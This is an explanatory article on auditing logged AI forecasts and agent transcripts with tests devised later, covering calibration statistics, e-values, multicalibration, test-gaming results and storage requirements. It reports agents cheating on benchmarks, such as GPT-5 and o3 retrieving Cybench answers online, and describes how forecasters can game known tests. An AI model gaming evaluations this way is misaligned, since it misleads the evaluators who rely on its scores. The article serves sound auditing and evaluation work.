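# Retroactive auditing of logged AI predictions with tests invented later

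## What a retroactive audit is and what it can claim

A retroactive audit checks an AI system's stored records with a test that did not exist when the system produced them. The records may be forecasts with probabilities attached, answers to questions, or transcripts of agents (AI systems that work through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line). Developers and evaluators store many of these records, and their methods for reading them keep improving, which gives them a reason to reexamine old ones. An auditor in 2026 can examine how a system behaved in 2023 without running it again, which may no longer be possible.

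How much to trust the result of a retroactive audit depends on what the auditor claims and how the test was devised. An invented example with small numbers illustrates both.

### The example: 2,000 forecasts

Suppose a company ran an AI forecaster during 2023 and kept 2,000 of its yes/no forecasts. Each entry holds the question, the date, the probability the system gave, and what eventually happened. A *log* is a stored record of a system's inputs, its outputs and, where known, the outcomes of its predictions. Logs can also contain tool calls, reasoning traces, timestamps and error codes, according to *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026).

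At the end of the year the company checked the forecaster's *calibration*, meaning the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. The system had given a probability of 80 percent on 500 questions, so about 400 of those events should have happened, and 392 did. Chance alone typically shifts such a count by about 9 in either direction (the standard deviation is √(500 × 0.8 × 0.2) ≈ 8.9), so the shortfall of 8 was no cause for concern. The forecasts at other probabilities looked equally good, and the forecaster passed.

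Three years later, an auditor writes a new test. It selects the questions about whether an organisation will meet a deadline it has announced, and compares the stated 80 percent with how often the organisations met their deadlines.

| Forecasts at 80 percent | Number | Expected to happen | Happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline questions | 200 | 160 | 144 |
| All other questions | 300 | 240 | 248 |
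| Total | 500 | 400 | 392 |

The events in the deadline questions happened 72 percent of the time, which looks like overconfidence. The company's overall check could not have shown this because the other 300 questions offset half of the shortfall.

### From a shortfall to a measure of evidence

A *test* here is any rule that takes a log and returns a measure of evidence against a stated claim, called the *null hypothesis*. For the deadline questions, the null hypothesis is that each of the 200 events had an 80 percent chance of happening. The arithmetic below also assumes that the events are independent, which is optimistic because one supply shortage can delay fifty projects at once.

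The crudest version of the test raises an alarm if 150 or fewer of the 200 events happened. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would set it off by chance 4.9 percent of the time. This is the test's *false alarm rate*, or type-I error rate.

A *p-value* is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. It measures degree, whereas the alarm either goes off or doesn't. For 144 or fewer events out of 200, the p-value is 0.004. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), a set of principles from the American Statistical Association, explains that a p-value describes the data in relation to a hypothesis and does not give the probability of the hypothesis itself. It warns against the easy mistake of reading 0.004 here as a 0.4 percent chance that the forecaster was calibrated.

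An *e-value* is a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true; large values are evidence against it. Ramdas and Wang (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, explain it as the payout on a bet of one dollar. Say a sceptic suspects, before counting anything, that deadline events happen only 70 percent of the time when the system gives them 80. The sceptic bets on each forecast in turn. If the event happens, the money shrinks by a factor of 0.7/0.8 = 0.875, and if it does not, the money grows by a factor of 0.3/0.2 = 1.5. Should the system's 80 percent be right, the average factor is 0.8 × 0.875 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 1, and the sceptic can expect no profit. Over the 200 questions in the log, the dollar becomes 0.875¹⁴⁴ × 1.5⁵⁶ ≈ 32.4 dollars. So the e-value is 32.4. (The bettor's running capital is a test martingale.)

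The inverse of an e-value is a conservative p-value, as Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021) note in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*. Here 1/32.4 is about 0.031, well above the 0.004 from the direct calculation. Ramdas and Wang's betting picture explains much of the gap. In it, fair contracts cost a dollar each, and the contract labelled r pays 1/r dollars if the p-value is r or less. A p-value of 0.004 corresponds to a payout of 250 dollars, but only for someone who had picked the contract labelled 0.004, and nobody knows to pick it until the result is in. Ramdas and Wang therefore describe p-values as akin to hindsight-optimal bets, and they consider p-values and e-values not comparable on one scale.

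E-values are also useful for old logs for a more practical reason. Somebody else decided when to stop recording, often for reasons nobody wrote down. Ramdas and Wang give the example of a scientist who inherits eight coin tosses, seven of them heads, and wants to know if the coin favours heads. If the plan was to toss eight times, the p-value is 0.035. If the plan was to toss until five heads came up in a row, which these tosses also fit, it is 0.078. The scientist cannot tell from the data which plan was used. A bet, fixed in advance, that heads come up 80 percent of the time gives an e-value of 0.8⁷ × 0.2 / 0.5⁸ ≈ 10.7, which is valid under either plan. The same problem arises with forecasts, where Arnold and colleagues point out that the classical calibration tests hold only for an evaluation period fixed in advance. In *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*,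 Henzi and Ziegel (2021) built e-values for comparing rival forecasts of yes/no events that remain valid if the user stops at any moment.

This tolerance holds only if the inherited record includes every toss from the beginning. If the previous owner dropped the first few tails, or handed over the best of several batches, no method that works from the data alone, including e-values, will help.

### Existence claims, counts and statistical claims

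"This transcript contains a fabricated result" is an existence claim. Someone can verify it by reading the passage, regardless of whether the passage was found through a keyword search, a tip-off, or months of looking for something embarrassing.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models for the US government, published an audit in 2025 that rests largely on claims of this kind. CAISI built a new tool to search for cheating in transcripts of AI agents attempting coding and hacking benchmarks. It had collected the transcripts for other purposes. One of the benchmarks, Cybench, asks an agent to break into a system and recover a secret string. Three times, OpenAI's GPT-5 solved a challenge by finding the string or a walkthrough online, and OpenAI's o3 did so once. Human reviewers checked every successful case that CAISI reported. In one transcript, GPT-5 downloads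 a walkthrough, searches it for the string and submits what it finds, and anyone with that transcript can confirm this.

Reading a transcript establishes what happened, but not always how to classify it. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis et al., 2026) describes an agent that broke into a web application with a secret key it apparently remembered from its training data. The key appears in the transcript, but neither the human grader nor the two AI models that also reviewed it could confidently classify using the key as cheating or as fair use of public knowledge. An existence claim therefore needs a definition of the behaviour as well as a quotation.

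For some purposes, an auditor needs only a handful of verified cases. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that the burden of proof depends on the goal, and give the example of a coding agent that deletes databases. Such deletions are rare and easy to confirm by hand, so the auditor should worry mainly about the ones the search missed.

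W. Edwards Deming's 1975 article *On Probability As a Basis For Action* distinguishes enumerative studies, which count how many items in a given collection belong to some class, from analytic studies, which provide a basis for action on the process that produced the items. "Forty of these transcripts contain a fabricated result" is an enumerative result. If every transcript in the archive was examined, the count is a complete answer for that archive, subject to the limitations of the method of investigation.

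The method has considerable limitations when applied to AI transcripts. The counting usually falls to a *scanner*, a program or language model that searches transcripts for a defined behaviour. Mohl and colleagues compared scanners with human graders on several flaws, including cases where an agent could access the answer it was meant to work out. Their scanner for this flaw, when run on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, caught 70 percent of the transcripts that humans had marked and correctly left 84 percent of the rest unflagged. On Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, it caught 42 percent and correctly left 95 percent unflagged. At those rates, in an archive of 1,000 transcripts where 100 have the flaw, GPT-5.4 would flag 70 of the 100 and 144 of the 900 sound ones, or 214 in all. Sonnet 4.6 would flag 42 and 45, or 87 in all. Having people check each flag would remove the false ones and leave 70 or 42, so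 a hand-checked count is best read as a minimum.

An audit's results also depend on its settings. CAISI (2025) combined the scores of several reviewer models and reported detections with an average confidence of at least 5 out of 10. A cut-off of 7 would have given the same number of detections or fewer. CAISI presents its figures as detections by its current tool and explicitly makes no absolute claim about how a model behaves.

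An audit of a small collection can come closer to a full census. Kirgis and colleagues reviewed agent logs from τ-Bench Airline, a simulated customer-service benchmark with 50 tasks. They used language models to find suspect tasks, then checked them by hand. They found errors in 25 of the 50, such as a reference answer that contradicted the airline policy given to the agent. With those tasks removed, the average share of tasks that an agent could be expected to solve five times out of five rose from 20.8 to 40.0 percent. The error rate is a solid finding about this benchmark, but not an estimate of how many tasks are faulty in others.

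"The system was overconfident on deadline questions" is a statistical claim that goes beyond the entries in the log. That 144 of 200 events happened is a count, which needs no statistical test. Overconfidence means that the events had less than an 80 percent chance of happening, so the forecaster's 80 percent would also tend to be too high on similar questions it never received. The log doesn't record the events' actual chances, so the auditor has to infer them and could be wrong even if every entry is correct. Deming makes the same point about factories, where a complete inspection of last week's output is still inconclusive about the process. He also holds that no statistical method can extrapolate to conditions outside those studied. The auditor can tell only from knowledge of the subject whether 2023 was an unusually bad year for deadlines.

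A claim about one transcript can easily turn into a claim about a rate without anyone noticing. For example, "the agent invented a result in this transcript", which one reader could check, becomes "the agent invents results", which is a claim about how often the agent does this.

*Data snooping* means choosing a test with knowledge of the data it will be run on, and it undermines only the statistical claim. The 4.9 percent, the 0.004 and the 32.4 have their stated meaning only if the auditor singled out deadline questions without regard to how they turned out. If the auditor read through the log, noticed that the deadlines had gone badly, and then wrote the test, those three figures lose that meaning, though the 144 is still correct. Wasserstein and Lazar ask researchers to disclose how many hypotheses they explored and how they chose which analyses to report, because readers cannot interpret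 a p-value without that information.

### What the system and the auditor could each have known

Late tests are useful because it is hard to prepare a system for them. Developers can tune a system towards the tests they know about, and a good score may then reflect the tuning. Nobody could tune a 2023 forecaster to a test written in 2026, and its logged entries cannot change now if the log is intact. Late tests also catch what the original evaluators overlooked. Kirgis and colleagues think that even the most rigorous evaluators cannot foresee every shortcut an agent will find. Evaluators can also miss flaws in their own set-up. In AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests, error messages showed the agent a file path containing the word "benchmark", which revealed that it was being evaluated. Dubois and colleagues note that this flaw was discovered only later.

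The same delay gives the test's designer time to learn the data. The designer may have read the log or a colleague's summary of it. Even a designer who has never opened it has lived through the three years since and may well remember which announced deadlines slipped. Reading logs is also how people come up with good tests. Dubois and colleagues tell analysts to explore transcripts by hand before building a scanner, but warn that exploration alone does not establish rigorous evidence. In the example, how strong the 32.4 is as evidence depends on whether the auditor knew how the deadline questions had turned out before deciding to test them, and none of the 2,000 entries records that.

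## Why predictions that passed the old tests can fail a new one

A pass, like the forecaster's in 2023, covers only the tests someone ran or, at best, a *test class*. A test class is a set of tests, fixed in advance, to which a guarantee applies.

### An event that happens every other day

Suppose an event happens on every odd-numbered day and never on an even-numbered one, for 100 days. A forecaster who says 50 percent every day is perfectly calibrated, because the forecasts predict 50 events and 50 happen. Testing the odd days separately reveals the problem. If the forecasts were right for those 50 days, the event would have happened about 25 times, give or take 3.5, but it happened 50 times.

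With a different sequence of outcomes, a constant forecast of 50 percent also passes the odd-even test. *Locally Adaptive Multi-Objective Learning* (Kaur, Gibbs and Jordan, 2026) uses outcomes that are all yes in the first half and all no in the second. The forecast is right on average overall, on odd days and on even days. To find the error, the auditor has to check earlier and later dates separately.

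| Times the event happened | All 100 days | Odd days | Even days | First 50 days | Last 50 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every other day | 50 | 50 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| First half only | 50 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 0 |
| Expected at 50 percent | 50 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

An auditor who runs both tests catches both patterns but would miss a third, in which the outcomes repeat yes, yes, no, no. That pattern gives 25 events on the odd days and 26 in the first half, so a constant forecast of 50 percent again passes both tests.

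### Groups and distinguishers

*Multicalibration* means calibration within every group on a list, as well as overall. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, introduced it as a standard of fairness. They had in mind, for example, a lender whose predictions are right on average for a disadvantaged community and wrong for its creditworthy members. Take a group S and a stated probability v, and look at the members of S who received the prediction v. If p\*ᵢ is the true probability for member i, the condition is

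|v − average of p\*ᵢ over those members| ≤ α

for every group on the list and every v, where α is a tolerance. (The formal version makes an exception for very small slices.) Nobody observes the true probabilities, so in practice the observed frequency stands in for their average. This works if the slice is large and the outcomes are sufficiently independent.

In the 2023 log, at v = 0.80, the gap is 0.016 (0.80 − 0.784) for all questions together and 0.08 (0.80 − 0.72) for deadline questions. With a tolerance of 0.05, the forecaster passes if "all questions" is the only group on the list, but appears to fail once the list also includes deadline questions.

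Hébert-Johnson and colleagues consider an auditor in a similar position, who knows the outcomes and finds a set of people who did better than the algorithm predicted. The algorithm may have missed a pattern it could have found, or these people may have been lucky. The researchers hold a predictor responsible only for groups that it could have identified efficiently from the data at hand.

Any forecaster who is ever uncertain will fail on a group that the auditor picks by its outcomes. Suppose an algorithm gives each of ten winter days in a city an 80 percent chance of rain, and it rains on eight of them. The mayor complains that the forecasts for the two sunny days were much too high. They were, but nobody could have told those two days apart from the other eight in advance. "Deadline questions" is a fair group because the wording of a question settles whether it belongs, while "questions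 about companies that later went bankrupt" is unfair because membership depends on what happened after the forecast.

Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, moved from groups to tests of a more general kind. Their idea is to take the stated probabilities at face value and simulate outcomes from them. Where the forecaster said 80 percent, a coin that lands heads 80 percent of the time decides whether the event "happened". A *distinguisher* is a procedure that receives a question together with an outcome, real or simulated, and returns 1 or 0. A predictor p̃ is *outcome indistinguishable* for a class 𝒜 of distinguishers, with tolerance ε, if every A in 𝒜 satisfies

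|Pr[A(i, o\*ᵢ; p̃) = 1] − Pr[A(i, õᵢ; p̃) = 1]| ≤ ε.

Here i is a randomly drawn question, o\*ᵢ is its real outcome, and õᵢ is a simulated one. The p̃ inside the brackets stands for the distinguisher's access to the predictor, which has four levels, from none to the predictor's full code.

The event that happens every other day shows how much depends on the class. Three distinguishers will do:

- One returns 1 if the event happened. It does so half the time on real outcomes and half the time on simulated ones, so the gap is 0.
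- One returns 1 if the day is odd and the event happened. The probability is 0.5 on real outcomes and 0.25 on simulated ones, a gap of 0.25.
- One returns 1 if the outcome fits the pattern (yes on odd days, no on even days). The probability is 1 on real outcomes and 0.5 on simulated ones, a gap of 0.5.

*Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* (Hu, Peale and Reingold, 2022) notes that when the class contains every possible distinguisher, the largest gap equals the average distance between the stated and the true probabilities. For this forecaster, that distance is 0.5 every day, so no distinguisher can find a larger gap. The forecaster therefore scored perfectly on the small class but gets the worst score a constant 50 percent forecast can get on the class of all distinguishers. Indistinguishability for one class does not guarantee indistinguishability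 for a larger class that contains it.

One exception is a new test that combines old ones, because the old results already limit how large its gap can be. Suppose the gap is at most 0.01 for "the event happened" and at most 0.01 for "the day is odd and the event happened". Then it is at most 0.02 for "the day is even and the event happened", because subtracting the second from the first gives that case. Perdomo and Recht (2025), in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*, prove a general lemma of this kind. The guarantee extends to weighted combinations of the features that the forecaster defended, and it weakens as the weights grow.

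### Passing a known test without knowing anything

So far we have assumed that the forecaster doesn't know the test in advance. A forecaster who does can score much better on it without learning anything about the world.

Perdomo and Recht give a simple example in which the test compares the average forecast with the average outcome. The forecaster says 0 percent on the first day. After that, it says 100 percent if the event happened the day before and 0 percent if it did not. The forecasts are the outcomes shifted by a day, so over T days the two averages differ by at most 1/T. If the event happens every other day, starting on the first, then over 100 days every forecast is certain and wrong, yet the average forecast is 50 percent, which exactly matches the average outcome.

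An ordinary calibration test would catch a forecaster if the event never happened on the days it said 100 percent. But forecasters can game calibration tests too. Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that someone who knows nothing about the process can be calibrated in the long run, whatever happens, by randomizing their forecasts. *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) reviews this result and later ones. Sandroni in 2003, and Olszewski and Sandroni in 2008, extended the result to *prequential* tests, which use only the outcomes and the forecasts made along the way. Most audits of a forecast log are prequential, because the log doesn't record what the system would have predicted if events had gone differently.

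Suppose that a forecaster who announces the true process passes the test with a probability of at least 95 percent, whatever that process is. Now imagine a game in which nature picks the process and the forecaster picks a theory to announce. If nature moves first and the forecaster sees the choice, the forecaster can announce the truth and pass at least 95 percent of the time. In reality the forecaster has to move first, but by the minimax theorem of game theory, the order of moves makes no difference in a game of this type when the players can randomise. The forecaster must therefore have a single random recipe for choosing a theory that passes about 95 percent of the time against every process. A process can be a fixed sequence of outcomes that occurs with certainty, so the recipe also passes about 95 percent of the time on every sequence.

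The theorem needs some technical conditions. Olszewski and Sandroni show that they hold if the test never needs infinitely many outcomes to accept a theory, which is true of any test on a finite log. The more interesting assumptions are about the forecaster, who must:

- know the test in advance;
- face a test that is fair to the truth for every possible process;
- keep the random draws hidden from whatever determines the outcomes;
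- have unlimited computing power.

The conclusion can fail if any of these is missing. The argument also shows only that a recipe exists. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) makes this point about the whole literature, and constructs a prequential test that an ignorant forecaster cannot game. That test is restricted to exchangeable processes, in which the order of the outcomes does not affect their probability. Deadlines in a log that spans a recession are unlikely to meet this condition.

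In a 2009 paper, Fortnow and Vohra found a prequential test that takes a lot of computation to game. A forecaster could game it in principle but might not have the computing power to work out how. This looks like the most promising approach for logs, since the test needs only recorded forecasts and outcomes.

Dekel and Feinberg showed in 2006 that some tests resist gaming even by a forecaster with unlimited computing power. Their proof relies on the continuum hypothesis, an assumption about the sizes of infinite sets that the standard axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009) proved a similar result without that assumption. Neither result helps an auditor much. Olszewski and Sandroni's test requires the forecaster's entire theory, including its predictions for histories that never occurred. It also guarantees only that every random recipe for producing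 forecasts fails on some sequences of outcomes. Olszewski and Sandroni expressly do not claim that an ignorant forecaster is likely to encounter such a sequence.

Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2017), in *On comparison of expert*, suggest comparing two forecasters instead of asking whether one of them is right. Their test uses the likelihood ratio, which is the probability one forecaster gave to the actual outcomes divided by the probability the other gave. The test can return "undecided", and if one forecaster knows the true probabilities, it never favors the other. It is defined for an infinite record, but an auditor who has two systems' forecasts for the same questions could try a finite version.

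### Whether a later test escapes

The 2023 forecaster could not have known which test an auditor would write in 2026. Whether the gaming results still apply depends on exactly what the forecaster did not know.

Suppose an auditor announces two tests, the odd-and-even test and the test by date, and promises to toss a coin later to choose between them. Each passes a truthful forecaster at least 95 percent of the time, so the coin toss followed by the chosen test does too. The forecaster in effect faces a single test with a random step, and the minimax argument applies as before. Olszewski and Sandroni prove a version of this for prequential tests that pass a truthful forecaster with probability one. If the forecaster knows the possible tests and their odds, some recipe will very probably pass whatever the outcomes, even if the forecaster doesn't know which test will be drawn.

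They also prove a result that seems to contradict this. For one particular family of randomly drawn tests, whatever recipe the forecaster uses, the tester will almost surely draw a test that the recipe fails on some sequences of events. Both results are true because these sequences differ from one test to the next, and only one sequence actually occurs. A forecaster can therefore choose a recipe that is unlikely to fail the drawn test on the sequence that occurs.

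An auditor therefore needs a test from outside the class that the forecaster could prepare for. Keeping the choice of test secret is not enough. Olszewski and Sandroni's 2008 paper showed that a forecaster can game any single prequential test that is fair to the truth, but no strategy games all such tests at once. A test from outside the prepared class can therefore catch an ignorant forecaster, but it may miss one whose errors have nothing to do with what the test measures.

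### Defending against tests that nobody has written

The opposite approach is to prepare for a class of tests so broad that it already contains most of those later auditors will think of. The basic technique is *defensive forecasting*. *Defensive Forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2005) starts from the bettor of the previous section, whose growing capital is evidence against the forecasts. Before each forecast, the bettor must reveal how much money S(p) she would stake at every possible forecast p. If the forecaster then says p and the outcome is y (1 for yes, 0 for no), the bettor's capital changes by S(p) × (y − p).

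The forecaster only has to find a probability p at which the bettor cannot win. If she would stake 3 − 5p dollars on "yes", the forecaster announces 60 percent, where her stake is zero. If she would stake 2 dollars on "yes" at any price, the forecaster announces 100 percent, so she gains nothing if the event happens and loses 2 dollars if it does not. As long as her stake S is a continuous function of p, the forecaster can always keep her capital from growing, whatever happens. The forecaster announces a p where the stake is zero if there is one, 100 percent if the stake is always positive, and 0 percent if it is always negative.

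The forecaster can defend against many tests at once by treating their bettors as a syndicate. Say there are 1,000 bettors, each starting with one dollar. The forecaster defends against their combined stake, so the syndicate never holds more than 1,000 dollars. Since no bettor can go below zero, no single bettor can hold more than 1,000 dollars either, so every test on the list has an e-value of at most 1,000.

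That cap is effective against strong patterns. Suppose an event happens every odd day, and a bettor who starts with one dollar gives it a 90 percent chance on odd days and 10 percent on even days. Each day the forecaster says 50 percent, her money grows by a factor of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. After 11 days she has 643 dollars, and a twelfth would take her to 1,157, which is over the cap, so the forecaster must have changed its forecast by then. With a million tests on the list instead of 1,000, the forecaster could keep saying 50 percent for 23 days, about twice as long.

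Such guarantees may not rule out weak patterns in a real log. The deadline questions gave an e-value of 32.4 after 200 questions, far below the cap of 1,000. At that rate, it would take about 400 deadline questions in total to reach the cap. A forecaster could therefore have guarded against 1,000 tests, including this one, and still have left a log in which this test gives 32.4. The guarantees limit how much evidence can accumulate, but the limit may be higher than a few hundred forecasts can reach.

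Defensive forecasting also requires the bettor's stakes to vary continuously with the forecast. Vovk and colleagues discuss a counterexample by Dawid in which the event happens exactly when the forecast is below 50 percent, so no definite forecast can be calibrated. Defensive forecasting moves its forecasts ever closer to 50 percent, and a test that cannot react to tiny differences in the forecast will not detect the problem. For tests with sharp boundaries, the forecaster has to randomise. *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (Vovk, 2007) derives the randomised version from the continuous one by smoothing the bettor's stakes.

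In February 2026, *Defensive Generation* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) extended this line of work to infinite classes of tests for outcomes more complicated than yes or no. Its algorithm can defend, for example, against every test that is a linear function of a language model's internal representation of a text, and it does this efficiently, without going through the tests one by one. But somebody has to choose the representation beforehand. The guarantee also weakens for tests with large weights, and the average error over T predictions shrinks only as 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as many predictions.

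#### Online multicalibration

In online multicalibration, a forecaster makes predictions one at a time, and an adversary may choose the outcomes to increase its error. The error is the gap between the predicted and actual number of events at each stated probability, summed over those probabilities, for the group where the sum is largest. Known algorithms keep it to about T^(2/3) × √(log of the number of groups) over T forecasts. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (January 2026) proves that no algorithm can improve on T^(2/3) in the worst case, even with only three groups, if group membership may depend on the forecast itself.

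For 2,000 forecasts, T^(2/3) is about 159 events, and the shortfall on deadline questions was 16. These rates leave out constant factors, so the comparison is only good to an order of magnitude. Still, a forecaster with the best possible worst-case guarantee could easily have produced that shortfall.

Recent algorithms do better when outcomes are less adversarial. The method in *Instance-Adaptive Online Multicalibration* (Huang, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2026) has an error of about √T, or 45 events, when there are no groups and the chance of the event stays the same throughout. If the chance changes a few times, dividing the record into J stable stretches, the error is about √(J × T), or 89 events for four stretches. The method also controls the bias on every unbroken run of forecasts, which limits opposite errors in the two halves of a record that would cancel out over the whole.

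Kaur and colleagues describe an earlier way to get such protection, which is to add every possible time interval to the list of tests. This raises the error bound less than one might expect, from √(T × log N) to √(T × (log N + log T)), where N is the original number of tests and T is the number of forecasts. For 1,000 tests and 2,000 forecasts, the increase is about 45 percent. Kaur and colleagues propose an alternative that adapts faster in their experiments on electricity demand and reoffending.

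These methods protect against a changing world but not against new kinds of groups. *Instance-Adaptive Online Multiclass Multicalibration* (October 2026) still starts with a known, finite family of groups. Very long lists of groups also require a lot of computation. *Improved and Oracle-Efficient Online ℓ₁-Multicalibration* (2025) gives a method whose average error falls as T^(−1/3), but it has to go through every group. A second method avoids this by using a subroutine to search for badly calibrated groups, but its error falls more slowly, as T^(−1/4). At 2,000 forecasts, again ignoring constants, the second method's error is 0.15, compared with 0.08 for the first.

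#### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) has the most ambitious list of tests. It studies a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Each probability is the market price of a share that pays one dollar if the statement is true. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no trader can make unlimited profit from its prices while risking only a finite amount. The traders include every strategy that a program can generate in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. This includes strategies nobody has written yet. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable algorithm can meet this standard.

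*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains intuitively why a logical inductor's prices must come to reflect any pattern that some fast program can find. If the prices ignored the pattern, a trader could exploit it forever. For example, a series of statements might be alternately true and false but all priced at 50 cents. A trader who buys a share in each true one and sells a share in each false one makes 50 cents every time, without limit. A logical inductor therefore has to stop pricing them all at 50 cents eventually.

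"Eventually" could be a very long time. A trader who makes a million dollars and then stops has not made an unlimited profit, so the standard allows it. One could replace the first 2,000 days of prices with arbitrary numbers and still have a logical inductor, because a finite stretch of bad prices yields only a finite profit. An auditor who knew that a logical inductor had produced a log of 2,000 forecasts could therefore infer almost nothing from that about how the forecasts will do on a new test. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as inefficient and ultimately impractical, with guarantees that hold only in the limit or with poor bounds on how soon they take effect.

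#### Information the forecaster never had

Even a list of every possible test would cover only tests that use information available to the forecaster. Dwork and colleagues point out that a genome identifies almost everyone uniquely but is no basis for predicting whether someone will repay a loan. If an analyst later adds better information about each person, and tests that use it, a predictor that once passed will probably fail. An auditor could do the same with the 2023 log by looking up how often each organisation had missed its earlier deadlines. If that record was public in 2023 but the forecaster never saw it, a failure may mean only that the forecaster predicted as well as it could from poor information.

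Dwork and colleagues propose fixing this by resuming training on the richer data until the predictor passes again. This improves later forecasts but doesn't change those already logged.

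## What must be stored for later tests to be possible

A later auditor can run only the tests that the stored records support. For forecasts, even a short record supports many tests. The prequential tests in the previous section use only the forecasts issued and the outcomes that followed. They are based on the *prequential principle*, which Dawid (1984) proposed in *Present Position and Potential Developments*. Under this principle, two forecasters with identical records get identical verdicts, even if one is an elaborate model and the other copies a betting site.

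Dawid and Vovk (1999) call this the weak principle in *Prequential probability*. They add a strong principle, that a test's error guarantees should hold without anyone knowing what the forecaster would have predicted if events had gone differently. The sceptic's bet on the deadline questions satisfies both, because its payouts depend only on stated probabilities and outcomes, and it is fair at those probabilities whatever the system would have forecast under other events. For tests of this kind, the auditor therefore needs only a list of forecasts and outcomes. The auditor needs more than this list for tests that depend on how the system would have answered questions nobody asked.

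### Four levels of access

The distinguishers in the previous section are meant to separate real outcomes from outcomes simulated with the system's probabilities. Dwork and colleagues sort them by how much access they have to the predictor, and give the example of a medical board auditing a program that estimates patients' chances of surviving five years.

| Level | What the board can examine | What someone must have stored |
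|---|---|---|
| No access | Patients' files with real or simulated outcomes | Files, outcomes, and the predictions needed for the simulation |
| Sample access | The same, plus the prediction for each patient | The same, with the predictions open to the board |
| Oracle access | The program's answers about any patient the board chooses | A copy of the program that still runs |
| Code access | The program's full implementation | The code and, for an AI model, its weights (the numbers it learned in training) |

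The first two levels need only a log, but an auditor who can't see the individual predictions in it may miss errors that cancel out. Suppose a forecaster gave a 90 percent chance on each of 100 questions and a 50 percent chance on each of another 100, and 70 events happened in each batch. The forecasts add up to 140 expected events, which matches the number that happened, so an auditor without the predictions will find nothing wrong unless the questions reveal which batch they came from. An auditor who has the predictions can see that the first batch had 20 fewer events than forecast and the second had 20 more.

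The test is much harder to pass when distinguishers have oracle access, meaning they can query the predictor. For distinguishers of size s (roughly, the number of elementary operations they perform) and a tolerance of ε, Dwork and colleagues show that a predictor of size about s/ε² can pass at the sample-access level. If the distinguishers can also query the predictor q times, the size of their construction grows to about s × q^(1/ε²), leaving out a constant in the exponent. Halving the tolerance quadruples the size of the first predictor, but it quadruples the exponent for the second. Under plausible assumptions about computation, no construction can avoid this kind of growth in every case. So in some cases a simple predictor can pass every log-based test in a class and fail once the auditor can query it. Dwork and colleagues take this as scientific support for letting auditors query risk-scoring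 tools, such as those US courts use, instead of giving them only past predictions.

*Consistency checks* are tests of this interactive kind. An auditor asks a system related questions and compares the answers. Suppose the 2023 log contains a forecast of 80 percent that a company will deliver a product by June, and the auditor wants to know what probability the system gave to the company not delivering by June. If the answer was 35 percent, the two forecasts add up to 115 percent instead of 100. Suppose a bettor used these forecasts as prices and bought two tickets, one paying a dollar if the company delivers by June and the other paying a dollar if it doesn't. The bettor would pay $1.15 and get back exactly one dollar, losing 15 cents whatever happened. The auditor can detect this error without knowing whether the company delivered.

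Most old logs cannot support the check, because nobody asked the second question. A log may contain a few pairs by chance, such as two questions about the same product, one with a June deadline and one with a December deadline. Otherwise the auditor needs a working copy of the system to answer the missing question. Even that may not be enough if the forecaster searched the web before answering, because a copy running in 2026 would find out what happened. The auditor would have to give the copy the search results from 2023, if anyone saved them.

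METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has asked for this kind of access after incidents with AI agents. According to The Decoder, it wants investigators to have complete transcripts and to be able to run every model involved, so they can try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations.

### The storage list

| Keep | What the auditor loses without it |
|---|---|
| Every output, with its outcome where there is one | The basic calibration check |
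| The exact prompt, including hidden instructions | The ability to assign a question to a group by its wording, or to ask it again |
| The model version and the software around it | The ability to separate two systems that ran under one name |
| Sampling settings, such as the temperature (how much randomness goes into an answer) and the number of attempts | Any idea of whether an answer was typical or one draw among many |
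| Search results, documents and tool outputs that the system received | The distinction between poor reasoning and poor information |
| The resolution rule, and the source that settled each question | The ability to check disputed outcomes |
| Times of the question, the answer and the outcome | Proof that a forecast came before the event |
| Unanswered, failed and deleted entries, with the reason | Any reliable rate |
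| A runnable copy of the system | Consistency checks and other new questions |

Some seemingly minor items, such as the resolution rule, can reverse a result. The forecasts for the deadline questions implied 160 events, and 144 occurred. If, in ten of the 56 missed deadlines, the organisation shipped to a few customers on time and to everyone else a month later, a lenient rule would count those ten as met. The total would then be 154, which is about one standard deviation below 160 and would not trigger the alarm set at 150. An auditor who has only the yes-or-no outcomes can't tell which rule the company applied in 2023, and by 2026 may be tempted to choose one.

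Without the model version, an auditor could miss a change in the system. If the supplier updated the model halfway through the year, the 144 events might consist of 82 out of 100 before the update and 62 out of 100 after it. The older model would then be well calibrated and the newer one badly overconfident, and the pooled rate of 72 percent would not be accurate for either.

Agent transcripts must be stored with more context than forecasts. Dubois and colleagues advise analysts to find out how the task was scored, which tools the agent had, and how many tokens (the word fragments models read and write) and steps it was allowed. In their example, agents attempting the Cybench hacking challenges could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt and submit as many answers as they liked. An agent could therefore succeed after many wrong guesses, and someone who found only the score years later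 would not know this.

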